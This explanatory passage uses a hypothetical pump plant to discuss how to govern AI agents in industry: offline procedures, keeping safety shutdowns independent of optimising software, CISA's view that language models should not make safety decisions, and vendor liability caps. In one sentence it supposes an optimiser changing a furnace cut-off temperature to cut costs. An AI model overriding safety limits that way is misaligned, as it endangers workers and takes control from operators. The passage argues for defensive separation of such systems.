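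IMDA similarly recommends procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline. Neither document sets a general performance threshold, which is sensible because an error rate that is tolerable for gasket orders would be unacceptable in a water supply. The pump plant therefore has to choose its own threshold, such as five errors in a weekly audit.

### Why safety shutdowns stay separate

A safety shutdown system stops equipment when continuing to run it would be dangerous, whereas a fallback controller keeps it running. Engineers keep the shutdown system separate from the software that optimises production, so that one fault can't disable both.

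Suppose the pump plant hardens shafts in a gas furnace, and software adjusts the temperature to save gas. The software lets the furnace overheat about once a year. A separate system then cuts off the gas, but fails once in 1,000 times. If the two systems fail independently, the furnace overheats dangerously about once in 1,000 years.

Now suppose both systems use the same temperature sensor, and one overheating in ten happens because this sensor reads too low. In those cases, the shutdown system gets the same false reading and does nothing. A dangerous overheating happens about once every ten years, even though the shutdown system itself is as reliable as before. A separate sensor for the shutdown system would cost very little compared with that risk.

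IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants, requires enough independence that ordinary control equipment can't compromise the safety function. Separation also makes testing easier. A vendor may update the optimising software every month, and if the shutdown function were part of the same program, engineers would have to retest it after each update.

The two systems are also designed for conflicting aims. Running equipment close to its limits often saves money, so an optimiser that could change the cut-off temperature might do so to reduce costs. Shutdowns are expensive and some are false alarms, which is a reason to improve the sensors, but not to let the optimiser determine when a shutdown is necessary.

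Language models are particularly unsuitable for this work because they can produce plausible but false information. CISA and its partners conclude that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The agencies place language models mainly in business systems, working on data exported from the control network, and prefer connections that send data out of that network without giving the AI permanent access to it. At the pump plant, the agent could read the furnace temperature and choose which shafts go in next, but it would have no connection that let it change the cut-off.

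### Who pays for a wrong order?

Even if a vendor's software causes a loss, the contract may make the customer bear most of it. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude indirect losses such as lost profit.

Suppose the pump plant pays $60,000 a year for its agent under such a contract. The agent orders the wrong bearings, production stops, and the plant loses $200,000. It can recover at most $60,000. If the contract treats the stopped production as an indirect loss, the plant may recover no more than the cost of the bearings.

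Vendors can reasonably argue in their defence that the customer sets the limits, maintains the stock records and decides which orders need approval. The customer could raise the limit from $1,000 to $50,000 without asking the vendor. If one order in 5,000 caused a $200,000 stoppage, the plant's 75,000 annual purchases would cause 15 stoppages costing $3 million in total, 50 times the vendor's fee. No vendor could accept that risk for that fee, and the plant shouldn't accept it either.

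The defence is much weaker when the vendor's controls fail. If the customer sets a limit of $1,000 and the vendor's guardrail lets an $1,800 order through, the customer's choice of limit didn't cause the loss. The same is true if the vendor replaces the model without notice and the new one misreads quantities. A fair contract would make the customer responsible for losses from orders within its limits, and give the vendor a higher liability cap for orders that its software should have blocked. To use this clause, the customer needs records of which limit and model version were in force at the time.

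New EU rules on product liability won't fill this gap. They treat software as a product and apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But they let only people, not companies, claim compensation, and they exclude damage to property used only for professional purposes.

Contracts can also help prevent losses. CISA and its partners advise operators of industrial systems to negotiate for details of every AI feature, the power to switch features off, and notice if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. IMDA suggests terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection, and advises companies to reconsider a deployment if the contract leaves gaps they can't tolerate. The drug company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, by default confines agents in a vendor's software to that vendor's platform, because the vendor may not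 have tested them elsewhere.

The plant can also negotiate with its suppliers for the right to cancel any order free of charge within two hours. A planner who spots a mistake in that time can then cancel the order and avoid the loss, and nobody has to argue about who was liable.
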